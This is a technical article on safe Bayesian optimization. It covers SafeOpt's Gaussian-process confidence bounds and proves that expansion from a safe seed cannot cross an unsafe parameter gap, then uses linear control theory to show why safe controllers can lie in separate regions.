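# Global safe Bayesian optimization: finding safe optima that cannot be reached from the initial safe parameters

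## Safe search from a known safe starting point

Safe Bayesian optimization methods tune an unknown system by trial and error under the rule that no trial may be unsafe, even early on, when there is hardly any data. Most of them descend from an algorithm called SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on the recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries. Roboticists adopted it soon afterwards because an unsafe trial can break a robot.

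*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a real robot arm with seven joints has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle beside it. Software called the policy reads the arm's state x (its position and velocity) and computes a command for the motors. The policy's behaviour depends on a few numbers called the policy parameters, and a denotes one complete setting of them. The most important are the gains, which determine how hard the motors pull towards the target. Low gains make the arm slow, while high gains may make it overshoot and hit the obstacle. Nobody has a model of the arm accurate enough to calculate the best gains, so an engineer has to try settings on the arm itself, and a single bad one can wreck it.

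### The problem

Every trial starts from the same state x0 and runs to its end. Such a run, with the sequence of states the arm visits, is a rollout. SafeOpt uses only two numbers from it, both noisy. The objective f(a) measures how well the arm did its job. The constraint g(a) measures safety, and the trial counts as safe when g(a) is at least 0. For an obstacle, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggest the smallest distance between robot and obstacle at any moment of the run. The task is then

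$$\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(a) \ge 0,$$

with the extra demand that g is at least 0 at every setting tried on the way. That demand is what separates safe Bayesian optimization from ordinary constrained optimization, where the final answer has to respect the constraint but the search may violate it freely. A system can have several constraints, and the method treats each of them alike, so one g is enough here.

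In the 2015 version, safety meant keeping the objective above a threshold. The algorithm had to avoid recommending films that the user would rate too low, or choosing stimulation that produced too weak a response. Berkenkamp and his co-authors separated safety from the objective because the two often conflict in robotics. For example, a high-gain controller can track its target closely on average and still overshoot.

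Without prior knowledge, an engineer couldn't be confident that any setting was safe to try first, so all these methods assume a safe seed, a set S0 of parameters known to be safe before the search starts. The seed may perform very poorly. Baumann and colleagues point out that, for the arm, gains that barely move it from its initial position are enough. An engineer may be able to find safe gains with a simulator that is too crude to find the best ones.

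### Predicting untried settings

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results of the trials so far and uses it to choose the next trial. This is useful when trials take much more time or money than computation. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result for every setting, tried or untried, and gives an error bar for each prediction.

Formally, a Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, one for each a, such that any finite number of them have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user specifies it mainly through a kernel k(a, a'), the covariance between the values at two settings. It is large for similar settings and fades towards zero for dissimilar ones. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the example of temperature sensors in a building: sensors close together show nearly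 the same reading, so one reading tells a lot about its neighbours and little about the far end of the corridor. After n trials with measured values y_n, and with a prior guess of zero everywhere, the posterior mean and variance at any setting a are

$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(a).$$

Here k_n(a) is the vector of covariances between a and the settings already tried, K_n is the matrix of covariances among those settings, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value k(a, a) minus a term that is larger when the trials are more informative about a.

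For example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the first trial gives the value y. At a setting whose kernel value with the tried setting is 0.9, the guess becomes 0.89y and the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.44. At a setting whose kernel value is 0.1, the guess is 0.1y and the standard deviation only drops to 0.995, so the trial gives almost no information about that setting.

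From these two quantities come the confidence bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

$$l_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) - \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(a), \qquad u_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) + \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(a).$$

The number β sets the width of the interval. The objective f and the constraint g each have their own pair of bounds, written l^f and u^f for f, and l and u for g.

Srinivas and colleagues used only the upper limit, testing whichever setting has the highest u^f. This rule favours settings that look good and settings about which little is known. It finds optima efficiently but does not account for safety. When Sui and colleagues ran it on one film viewer's ratings, starting from a favourite (*Return of the Jedi*) and using the average rating as the safety threshold, its fourth recommendation fell below that threshold.

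Safety depends on the lower limit l. With probability at least 1 - δ, the true function must lie between l and u at all settings and in all iterations simultaneously, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. An error bar that is correct 99% of the time at each individual setting is not enough, because a search may visit hundreds of settings and the error bar could be wrong at some of them.

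Data alone cannot support such a statement, because a function could always dip below zero between two tested points. The standard remedy is to assume that f and g are not too wild, in a sense that the kernel defines. Weighted sums of kernel functions, together with their limits, form a space called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and every function in it has a norm that grows as the function becomes rougher relative to the kernel. If the norm is at most a known number B, then Berkenkamp and his co-authors can set

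$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have carried about the functions, and the bounds hold jointly with probability at least 1 - δ. So B feeds straight into the width of the safety margin, and in practice nobody knows it. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that implementations had replaced the formula with rules of thumb, such as multiplying the standard deviation by 2 or 3. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function. With the factor 2, 2,862 runs contained an unsafe trial. With a sound formula and the true norm, none did. With the same formula and an understated norm, 1,338 did, where the chosen δ of 0.01 allows for about 100. Overstating B is no way out either, since the intervals can become so wide that the search never leaves its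 seed. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, still describe a tight bound on the norm as notoriously difficult to obtain.

### One iteration of SafeOpt

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change per unit of distance. If L_a is the Lipschitz constant for changes in the parameters, and d(a, a') is the distance between two settings a and a', then g(a) and g(a') differ by at most L_a d(a, a'). Baumann and colleagues consider this constant easier for an engineer to judge than a norm, because it is a limit on slope. The algorithm works on a finite grid of settings and repeats the following steps.

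The algorithm first updates the bounds with the latest measurement. If a new bound is looser than the old one, it keeps the old one, so the lower bound l never falls and the upper bound u never rises. A setting classified as safe therefore stays classified as safe.

Next comes the safe set, the settings certified safe so far with high probability:

$$S_n = \{\, a' : l_n(a) - L_a\, d(a,a') \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a \in S_{n-1} \,\}.$$

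Suppose the arm clears the obstacle by at least 6 centimetres at some certified gain setting, and the clearance can change by at most 50 centimetres per unit of gain. Then every setting within 0.12 units of it is also safe and is added to the safe set, because g(a') ≥ g(a) - L_a d(a, a') ≥ l(a) - L_a d(a, a') ≥ 0. This holds whenever the confidence bounds and the Lipschitz constant are valid.

Testing every certified setting would waste trials, so SafeOpt picks out two useful kinds. Expanders are settings whose test might enlarge the safe set:

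$$G_n = \{\, a \in S_n : u_n(a) - L_a\, d(a,a') \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a' \notin S_n \,\}.$$

This is the same test as before with the optimistic limit in place of the pessimistic one. If the clearance in the example could be as much as 10 centimetres, a lucky measurement might certify settings up to 0.2 units away, and the setting is an expander if anything uncertified lies within that distance. Maximizers are settings that might still turn out to be the best of the safe set:

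$$M_n = \{\, a \in S_n : u^f_n(a) \ge \max_{a' \in S_n} l^f_n(a') \,\}.$$

A setting leaves this group once the upper confidence bound on its performance falls below the lower confidence bound for another safe setting.

The next trial tests the most uncertain setting in either group, the one with the widest interval between its lower and upper limits for f or g. Early on, this is usually a setting near the edge of the safe set, where the model's predictions are least certain. Once measurements there are close to the safety limit, the trials alternate between expanding the safe set and comparing good candidates. The search can stop when the widest remaining interval is below a chosen precision ε and the safe set no longer grows. It then returns the safe setting with the highest l^f.

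Sui and colleagues tried testing only the most promising certified setting, without selecting expanders separately. On 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each, this did worse on average. Settings at the edge of the safe set often perform poorly, so a search that tests only promising settings skips them and gets stuck.

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran this loop on hardware, tuning two gains of a small commercial quadrotor that had to shift its position by one metre. They deliberately kept settings in the search range that would certainly crash the drone. They defined "unsafe" as performing clearly worse than the initial controller, which was stable but poor. Over 30 flights the algorithm found a smooth, fast controller and tested no unsafe setting. They used the practical version of the algorithm, with the rule-of-thumb factor 2 and no Lipschitz constant, which certifies a setting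 whenever its own lower limit l(a) is at least 0. With valid confidence bounds this version is still provably safe, but it is harder to prove that it explores everything it could.

### What the 2015 theorem guarantees

Sui and her co-authors assume a non-empty safe seed, a known Lipschitz constant, a known bound on the norm and bounded noise. Under these conditions they prove two statements, which hold together with probability at least 1 - δ:

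- every trial is safe;
- after a finite number of trials, the setting that SafeOpt recommends is within ε of the best value in the reachable set.

The reachable set is everything that repeated certified expansion from the safe seed could ever add, given measurement precision ε. The theorem also limits how long this takes. It is enough to run t trials, where t is the smallest whole number with

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t \gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,(|R| + 1)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

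In this formula, |R| is the number of settings that expansion could reach with perfect measurements, and C depends only on the noise. A larger reachable set or a finer precision requires more trials. The second statement holds because the uncertainty among expanders and maximizers keeps shrinking as long as the safe set doesn't change. Once that uncertainty is below ε, either the set grows again or no reachable settings are left to certify. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended both statements to the case of separate constraints.

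The benchmark in the second statement is the best setting in the reachable set, which may not be the best safe setting overall. Suppose that low gains are safe for the arm, a middle range swings it into the obstacle, and higher gains beyond that range are safe again and perform far better. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a curve that has two safe stretches, with the higher peak in the right-hand one. If SafeOpt starts on the left, it finds the top of the left stretch and stops, having met its guarantee. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) encountered separate safe regions like these when they tuned a real arm. Can a search find the best safe setting beyond an unsafe gap without ever running an unsafe trial?

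## Why expansion from a safe seed cannot cross an unsafe gap

However long SafeOpt runs, it cannot expand across a region of unsafe parameters. The proof is short and shows which assumptions a method would have to give up to cross such a region.

### The reachable set

Sui and colleagues define the reachable set through a single round of expansion. Suppose that trials have narrowed the interval between l and u to at most ε at every setting in a set S. The lower bound l(a) is then at least g(a) - ε, and one round of certification yields at least

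$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, a' : g(a) - \epsilon - L_a\, d(a,a') \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a \in S \,\}.$$

This is the one-step reachability operator. It is SafeOpt's own test with g(a) - ε in place of l(a). The new settings are safe to try, so the algorithm can measure them too and run another round from the larger set. Repeating this without end gives the closure of the operator, which is the reachable set:

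$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) = \lim_{n \to \infty} R_\epsilon^n(S_0).$$

On a finite grid the set can only grow a finite number of times, so the process comes to a halt by itself.

### An example with two safe stretches

A system with one state and one parameter is enough to show the process in numbers. Let x be the distance from a target. A constant disturbance pushes the system away from the target, and a controller pulls it back with strength k(a):

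$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - k(a)\,x, \qquad k(a) = 1 + 4a^2, \qquad x_0 = 0.$$

(This k is a gain and has nothing to do with the kernel.) The parameter a can take any value from -1.2 to 1. The solution is x(t) = (1 - e^{-k(a)t})/k(a), which rises steadily and settles at 1/k(a) without overshooting. A run is safe when |x| never exceeds 0.5, so for a long run the constraint is

$$g(a) = 0.5 - \frac{1}{1 + 4a^2}.$$

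A setting is therefore safe when |a| is at least 0.5. The safe settings run from -1.2 to -0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, with an unsafe gap of width 1 between them. A smaller offset is better because the system settles closer to its target. The best setting overall is a = -1.2, with an offset of 0.148, and the best on the right-hand side is a = 1, with an offset of 0.20.

The slope of g is steepest around a = 0.29 and a = -0.29, where it is just under 1.30, so L_a = 1.30 is a valid Lipschitz constant and nearly the smallest one. Let the safe seed be a = 0.8, with exact measurements (ε = 0). The margin at the seed is g(0.8) = 0.219, which certifies everything within 0.219/1.30 = 0.169 of the seed, down to about 0.63 on the left. The margin there is 0.115, enough to go on to 0.54. The next steps lead to 0.51 and 0.503. The steps keep getting shorter because the margin falls to zero at 0.5. Close to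 0.5, each step covers about three quarters of the remaining distance, so the search never passes 0.5.

On the right there is no unsafe gap, and the search certifies a = 1 as safe by the second step. It therefore ends at a = 1 with an offset of 0.20 and misses a = -1.2, where the offset is about a quarter smaller.

### Why no chain of steps leaves the seed's region

Suppose that setting a certifies setting a', which means that g(a) is at least L_a d(a, a'). Take any setting b that is no farther from a than a' is. Then

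$$g(b) \ \ge\ g(a) - L_a\, d(a,b) \ \ge\ g(a) - L_a\, d(a,a') \ \ge\ 0,$$

so b is safe as well. A measurement at a that certifies a' therefore certifies a whole ball around a, with a' on its edge. The ball contains the straight line from a to a', and every setting on that line is safe.

The next step starts from a setting certified in this way, so joining the lines gives an unbroken path of safe settings from the seed to every setting the search certifies. If an unsafe gap separates a setting from the seed, no such path exists, and the search can never certify that setting. Expansion therefore stays within the connected components of the safe region that contain settings from the seed.

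Noise doesn't change this, because the algorithm uses l(a) instead of g(a), and a valid lower bound is never larger than the true value, so the balls can only get smaller. A grid doesn't change it either, because the Lipschitz constant also limits how much g can change between grid points. A Lipschitz constant that is too small would let the search cross the gap, but only by wrongly certifying the gap as safe. With L_a = 0.2 in the example, the seed at 0.8 would certify everything down to about -0.30, including a = 0, where the state settles at twice the permitted value.

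In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter and colleagues (2024) make the same argument using the line between the two settings. They call the inability to cross the barrier a fundamental limitation of Lipschitz-based methods and add that even knowing the Lipschitz constant exactly around the barrier would not help.

A different measure of distance doesn't help either. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, avoid the Lipschitz constant by replacing L_a d(a, a') with the norm of g multiplied by a kernel distance,

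$$d_k(a,a') = \sqrt{2\,(k(a,a) - k(a,a'))},$$

where k is the kernel again. The usual kernels fall steadily with ordinary distance. The settings within a given kernel distance of a then form an ordinary ball (or an ellipsoid, if the kernel treats some parameters as more sensitive than others), and the proof goes through as before. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, the search still converges to a point that safe steps can reach from the initial region.

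### Connected does not mean reachable

A safe path is necessary for expansion, but it may not be enough. On a grid with spacing h, any uncertified setting is at least h away from every certified one, so a setting can certify a new one only if its margin is at least ε + L_a h.

Could a longer step from farther back skip over a setting with less margin than that? Suppose a certifies a' at precision ε, and b is a grid point on the line between them. Then the Lipschitz bound gives

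$$g(b) \ \ge\ \epsilon + L_a\, d(b,a') \ \ge\ \epsilon + L_a\, h,$$

so every grid point that a step skips has at least the required margin. With a single parameter, one safe setting whose margin is below ε + L_a h is thus enough to stop the search. With several parameters the search may find a way around, unless such settings close off the whole passage. A narrow neck of this kind has the same effect as a gap.

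The search can also fail to cross a safe region where the margin is small. If the limit on |x| in the example is raised from 0.5 to 1.01, every setting is safe, because the state never settles above 1. The margin is smallest at a = 0, where it is 0.01. With the precision and the grid spacing both set to 0.01, a setting needs a margin of 0.01 + 1.30 × 0.01 = 0.023 to certify its neighbour. Starting from 0.8, the search gets as far as a = 0.05, finds a margin of only 0.020 and stops, so it misses the best setting. This happens partly because L_a is the steepest slope anywhere, whereas g is almost flat around a = 0.

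A more precise search can cross a neck, but not a gap. With a precision and a grid spacing of 0.004, the required margin falls to 0.0092, and the search gets through the neck. However, the number of trials that suffices according to the 2015 theorem rises by a factor of more than 30, because ε is squared in the bound and the finer grid has many more reachable settings. With the original limit of 0.5, the search cannot cross at any precision.

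Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues (2019), in *Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework*, show both situations on one test function. They assume a single parameter, a known Lipschitz constant and noise bounded by a known amount, and don't use a Gaussian process. Their algorithm measures at the two ends of the certified interval and moves the ends outward. When an end gets stuck, it repeats the measurement, up to 15 times in their examples, because a reading with favourable noise gives a better lower bound. With a safety threshold of -0.85, the search ends in a stretch that doesn't contain the global maximum. Lowering the threshold to -1.1 makes the dip between the two stretches barely safe, and the search reaches the stretch with the maximum after what they describe as a huge number of evaluations in the dip.

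*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) lists the algorithm of Sergeyev and colleagues among the methods for separate safe regions and describes it as handling small gaps, where the constraint briefly falls a little below the threshold. But Sergeyev and colleagues write that there is no way through an unsafe zone to a region without a safe starting point of its own, which is consistent with the proof above. Their algorithm crosses a neck, where the safe region narrows but stays connected.

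The choice of trials also affects how quickly a search crosses a neck. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) built a function whose best safe setting lies beyond a long neck, where values stay just above the threshold, with a lesser peak on the other side of the seed. SafeOpt took longer to cross the neck when its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high. Their own method, which has no Lipschitz constant, picks trials by how much they are likely to reveal about the safety of uncertified settings. Once it had finished exploring the lesser peak, it concentrated on the neck and crossed it.

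### Could any safe algorithm do better?

So far, this limit applies to only one way of expanding. Sui and colleagues go much further and consider it easy to see that no algorithm that learns the function only to precision ε can ever establish that a setting outside the reachable set is safe. They conclude that we cannot hope for any safe algorithm to find the global optimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise describe the reachable set as the best possible without violating the constraints.

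The claim has a neat proof. Write R for the reachable set, and consider the most pessimistic constraint that is compatible with everything the search can learn there:

$$w(b) = \max_{a \in R}\,\big[\, g(a) - \epsilon - L_a\, d(a,b) \,\big].$$

The function w satisfies the same Lipschitz bound as g. Inside R it equals g - ε, so an algorithm measuring with precision ε cannot distinguish them there. (If the seed's margin is below ε, w needs a small correction at the seed.) Outside R, w is negative, because any setting where it was at least 0 would have passed the test and been included in R. If w were the true constraint, any trial outside R would therefore be unsafe, and the algorithm cannot rule this out.

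In the example with the limit of 0.5 and exact measurements, w agrees with g from 0.5 upwards and then falls in a straight line to -2.21 at a = -1.2. Every measurement SafeOpt could make fits both functions, even though a = -1.2 is the best setting under g and the worst under w.

The proof is sound, but it depends on four premises, and each of them can fail in practice.

The argument assumes that the algorithm knows nothing about g except its regularity, here the limit on its slope. An engineer often knows more. In the example, a affects the system only through its square, so a and -a behave identically. An engineer who knows this can certify -0.8 as soon as 0.8 is known to be safe, then reach -1.2 in three more steps of ordinary expansion. The pessimistic function w isn't symmetric, so the engineer can rule it out as a candidate for g.

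The proof also assumes that nobody can stop a trial once it has begun. Sui and colleagues chose this deliberately. They work in the bandit setting, where a decision produces a result but does not move a system from one state to another. They contrast it with earlier work that called a policy safe if the system could recover from any state it visited. They write that this approach is more general, but that safe policies do not always exist, the algorithms are far more complex and there are no convergence guarantees. The bandit setting describes film recommendation well, but a robot's trial takes time, and bad parameters do their damage only at some point during the trial. At a = 0, in the middle of the gap, the state of the example follows x(t) = 1 - e^{-t} and doesn't reach 0.5 until t = 0.69. Nothing unsafe happens before then, and GoSafe and GoSafeOpt use this time to intervene.

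The search also cannot cross the gap because no trial may be unsafe. Bottero and colleagues measured the effect of dropping this rule on 50 pairs of random functions of two parameters. An ordinary search that was free to test anything found the global optimum, which was usually better than the best reachable setting, but it violated the constraint several hundred times as often as SafeOpt did. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm a violation does, which is smaller for a disappointing film recommendation than for a broken arm.

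Finally, the proof assumes that all the data come from the seed and the search that expands from it. One known safe setting on the far side of the gap would be enough to start a second expansion there. The algorithm of Sergeyev and colleagues accepts any number of safe starting points, expands from each one and merges the regions that meet. Li and colleagues note that domain experts would have to supply safe data from each separate region, which makes these algorithms harder to deploy. They instead borrow data from a related task.

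### Certifying each setting by its own bound

The premise about regularity is less certain than it looks, even for SafeOpt. The reachability operator uses only the Lipschitz constant, but the confidence bounds use the norm bound B, which constrains g much more than a limit on its slope does. Could this extra information let the search cross a gap?

To use it, the algorithm has to judge each setting by its own lower bound, as in the quadrotor experiment. Sui and colleagues already note that setting the Lipschitz constant to infinity makes the algorithm rely on this test alone. A version of their theorem still holds if the algorithm uses both this test and the Lipschitz test, but the number of trials then depends on the size of the whole grid instead of the reachable part. Recent methods, such as that of Tokmak and colleagues (2026), use the bound alone. The proof with the balls doesn't apply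 to this test, so a setting on the far side of a gap could pass it even if every setting in between fails.

Bottero and colleagues also certify settings this way, so they had to redefine the reachable set to match. A new setting belongs to the set if it would be certified by every Gaussian process whose bounds contain the true constraint and whose uncertainty on the current set is at most ε. This definition does not require the set to be connected. They still hold that finding the global optimum is in general impossible without unsafe trials, and their guarantee covers only the best setting in the reachable set.

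A simple case shows how hard a jump is. Let the prior variance be 1, and suppose there has been one exact measurement, g(a) = y. If the kernel value between a and a' is ρ, the lower bound at a' is

$$l(a') = \rho\, y - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}.$$

A function whose norm is at most B never exceeds B here, so y is at most B. The formula that makes the bounds valid gives a √β of at least B. The lower bound is therefore negative whenever ρ is below about 0.71, however good the measurement was. With the common Matérn-5/2 kernel, ρ falls to 0.71 at a distance of about 0.7 lengthscales, where the lengthscale sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Several measurements together can keep the lower bound above zero at greater distances than one can.

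Li and colleagues prove a limit for any number of measurements. Take N measurements with noise variance σ², scaled so that the average of their squares is at most 1, and a kernel that fades with distance and has prior variance 1. Let a' be a setting so far from all the data that its kernel value with each measured setting is at most κ, where κ is smaller than σ/√N. The predicted mean at a' can then be at most Nκ/σ², and the variance is still at least 1 - Nκ²/σ². For a safety threshold of 0, it follows that

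$$P\big(g(a') \ge 0 \mid \text{data}\big) \ \le\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{N\kappa/\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1 - N\kappa^2/\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Far from the data κ is close to zero, and the right-hand side approaches one half. The model falls back on its prior, and the prior gives even odds. A search that uses the factor 2 needs a probability of Φ(2), or 97.7%. There must therefore be a radius beyond which it certifies nothing. This holds whatever rule the search uses to pick its trials. Li and her co-authors also show that such a radius exists for negative thresholds, unless the threshold is so low that the prior alone already declares every setting safe.

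In one worked example with ten measurements, a noise variance of 0.01 and a Matérn-5/2 kernel with a fitted lengthscale of about 0.126, the radius is 0.563, but the second safe region is more than 0.7 away. Collecting more data in the first region hardly changed the certified area. In practice, models certify less than the theorem would allow, because the theorem assumes the most favourable data.

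However, the theorem holds for a fixed number of measurements, and the radius grows as measurements accumulate. With the noise and lengthscale of the paper's example, the same calculation gives a radius of about 0.72 for 100 measurements and 0.86 for 1,000. The radius also grows in proportion to the lengthscale. In the running example, where the gap has width 1, the theorem rules out a jump after ten measurements with the same noise only if the lengthscale is below about 0.22. So the theorem explains why jumps are rare but doesn't prove them impossible.

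With unlimited data, whether uncertainty across a gap can vanish depends on the kernel. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (Vazquez and Bect, 2009) shows that for a large class of kernels, including the Matérn family, the prediction error at a point can shrink to zero only if measurements come arbitrarily close to that point. Data from one side of a gap then always leave some uncertainty on the other side. The Gaussian (squared-exponential) kernel lacks this property. Its functions are so smooth that exact knowledge of one stretch determines them everywhere else, so in principle distant data can remove the uncertainty. This kernel is very popular, and Sui et al. used it for their random test functions.

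Hübotter and colleagues demonstrated such a jump on a test function with three safe bumps separated by unsafe barriers. The algorithm started with safe settings on two of the bumps and, using only the Gaussian process to certify safety, extended the safe set past a barrier to the third. The evidence is limited to one constructed function and a start that already included two of its three bumps. The jump also depends entirely on the kernel being right about a region with no measurements. If the kernel is wrong there, the algorithm can certify an unsafe setting with the same confidence, and the mistake would first show up when that setting is tried.

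## How safe controllers come to lie in separate regions

The example with two safe stretches was constructed to have a gap. As evidence that real controllers also have such gaps, Baumann and colleagues cite linear systems theory, where the gains that keep a system stable can form several separate regions. They also found separate regions in experiments with a Furuta pendulum (a pendulum on a rotating arm), and Sukhija and colleagues found them with a robot arm.

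The state x of a linear system follows dx/dt = Mx, where the matrix M depends on the physics and the controller's gains. The system is stable if all eigenvalues of M have negative real parts, so that every disturbance dies out. If even one eigenvalue has a positive real part, the state grows exponentially from almost any start and exceeds any limit in a long enough rollout. Safe gains must therefore lie in the stable regions, except for borderline gains at which a disturbance neither grows nor dies out.

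A gap can separate the safe settings even when the stable settings form one connected region. In the earlier example, the state settles for every a, and the gap comes entirely from the limit on |x|. Theorems about stability can therefore show that a gap is likely, but they can't rule one out.

### One gain with two stable intervals

D-decomposition is a method for finding all the stable gains of a linear system. Gryazina and Polyak (2005), in *On the Root Invariant Regions Structure for Linear Systems*, trace the idea to 1876 and credit Neimark with its final form in the 1940s. They extended the method to more general controllers in *Stability regions in the parameter space* (2006).

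The eigenvalues are the roots of the characteristic polynomial, and they move continuously as the gains change. As long as the polynomial keeps its degree, the number of unstable roots can change only when a root crosses the imaginary axis. The method finds every gain at which this happens. These gains divide the parameter space into regions, and testing one setting in each region shows whether the whole region is stable.

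Feng and Lavaei (2020), in *Connectivity Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Static Decentralized Controllers*, give an example with three states and one gain. If a is that gain (with its sign reversed), the characteristic polynomial is

$$p(s,a) = s^3 + (1+0.2a)\,s^2 + (0.2a-1)\,s + (0.85a-5).$$

A root on the imaginary axis has the form s = iω. Substituting this and separating the imaginary and real parts gives two equations:

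$$\omega\,(0.2a - 1 - \omega^2) = 0, \qquad 0.85a - 5 - (1+0.2a)\,\omega^2 = 0.$$

The first equation holds if ω = 0, and the second then gives a = 5.88. It also holds if ω² = 0.2a - 1, which turns the second equation into 0.04a² - 0.85a + 4 = 0, with the solutions 7.03 and 14.22. These three gains divide the line into four intervals:

| Gain a | Unstable roots | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| below 5.88 | 1 | no |
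| 5.88 to 7.03 | 0 | yes |
| 7.03 to 14.22 | 2 | no |
| above 14.22 | 0 | yes |

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. The product grows with the square of a, while the last coefficient grows only in proportion to a. The last coefficient is larger over a range of gains, but the product exceeds it at every gain above 14.22, so all of those gains are stable. An engineer who starts at a = 6 and expands from there cannot reach them and is confined to an interval of width 1.15.

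The instability in this gap is mild. At a = 10, with time in seconds, the oscillation's amplitude takes about 29 seconds to double. In a ten-second rollout it would grow by just over a quarter, and the trial might well count as safe. Whether a gap in stability is also a gap in safety therefore depends on the safety limits and the length of the rollout.

### Which sets of controllers are connected

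The most favourable case is static state feedback, where the controller measures every state, computes its commands as fixed multiples of the states and can vary all of these multiples freely. For any linear system whose properties don't change over time, the stabilizing gains then form one connected set. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, give a short proof. Write the system as dx/dt = (A + BF)x, where F is the matrix of gains. It is stable if and only if some positive definite matrix P satisfies

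$$(A+BF)P + P(A+BF)^\top \prec 0,$$

meaning that the left-hand side is negative definite. The unknowns F and P are multiplied together here, but with Z = FP the condition becomes linear in P and Z. The pairs (P, Z) that satisfy it form a convex set, which is connected, and F = ZP⁻¹ depends continuously on the pair. The set of stabilizing F is therefore connected too, although it is generally not convex.

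Static output feedback is less favourable because the controller receives only some measurements instead of the whole state. With one measurement and one command, there is one gain to tune. Feng and Lavaei prove that for a controllable system with n states, the stabilizing gains form at most n/2 intervals, rounded up. The cubic example reaches this limit with its two intervals. Gryazina and Polyak constructed a family of discrete-time systems with n/2 intervals, rounded down, so the number of intervals can grow with n.

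The limit applies only if the gain acts through a single input and a single output. *Geometry of the stability domain in the parameter space* (Gryazina and Polyak) describes a discrete-time system with only two states in which one parameter, a, scales two feedback channels. The system is stable for |a| below 0.255 and for |a| between 0.745 and 1.345, so the stable values of a form three separate intervals.

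The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states in decentralized control, where several controllers each measure only part of the state. The gains that would need the missing information are fixed at zero. Feng and Lavaei constructed systems with n states whose stabilizing gains form at least 2^(n-1) separate regions. In their example with three states, each of two gains must be either below -2 or above 1, which gives four regions. Such systems could be rare, so they also drew the matrix entries of a related family at random. The expected number of regions was still at least 1.5^(n-2), or almost 1,500 for 20 states. But this family has a special chain-like structure, so the result doesn't show how common separate regions are among real machines.

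Feng and Lavaei prove that enough damping on every state makes the set of stabilizing gains connected, whatever the control structure. In the cubic example, shifting every root to the left by only 0.025 closes the gap.

Finally, a dynamic controller has internal states of its own, for example to estimate quantities it can't measure. Zheng and colleagues consider controllers with exactly as many internal states as the system and no direct path from measurement to command. If the system is controllable and observable, the stabilizing controllers form at most two regions. Take the unstable system dx/dt = x + v with the controller

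$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = a_1\xi + a_2x, \qquad v = a_3\xi,$$

where ξ is the internal state and v the command. It is stable when a₁ < -1 and a₂a₃ < a₁. The product a₂a₃ has to be negative, so neither factor can pass through zero, and there is one region with a₂ positive and another with a₂ negative.

This gap does no harm because changing the signs of a₂ and a₃ together only changes the sign of ξ, so the controller gives the same commands, provided ξ starts at zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two regions always mirror each other in this way, so a search that stays in one misses nothing. There is only one region if a controller with one fewer internal state can also stabilize the system, which is always possible if the system is stable by itself. However, the theorem does not cover controllers with fewer internal states or searches that vary only some of the parameters.

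### Fixing some gains can cut a region in two

Engineers usually tune only a few parameters and leave the rest at their current values. The quadrotor experiment, for example, varied two gains. Such a search covers only a slice of the full set of controllers, and a slice through a connected set can consist of several separate pieces, as a straight cut through a horseshoe can leave two cross-sections.

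A system with two states from Feng and Lavaei shows how this happens. With a third gain a₃ added, its matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 + a_2 \\ -(0.5 + a_1) & -a_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Feng and Lavaei keep a₃ at zero and tune only a₁ and a₂. The system is then stable when (0.5 + a₁)(0.5 + a₂) is positive, so both gains must be above -0.5 or both below it. These two regions touch only where both gains equal -0.5, and there the second state never settles.

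For the quadratic cost that Feng and Lavaei chose, the best controller in the upper region has a cost of 12.88 and the best one in the lower region has a cost of 18.08, about 40% more. An ordinary gradient search that they started at a₁ = a₂ = -2 ended at the worse of these two controllers. For state feedback in general, every stabilizing gain matrix is the unique optimum for some quadratic cost, so an engineer can't rule out a region without looking at the objective.

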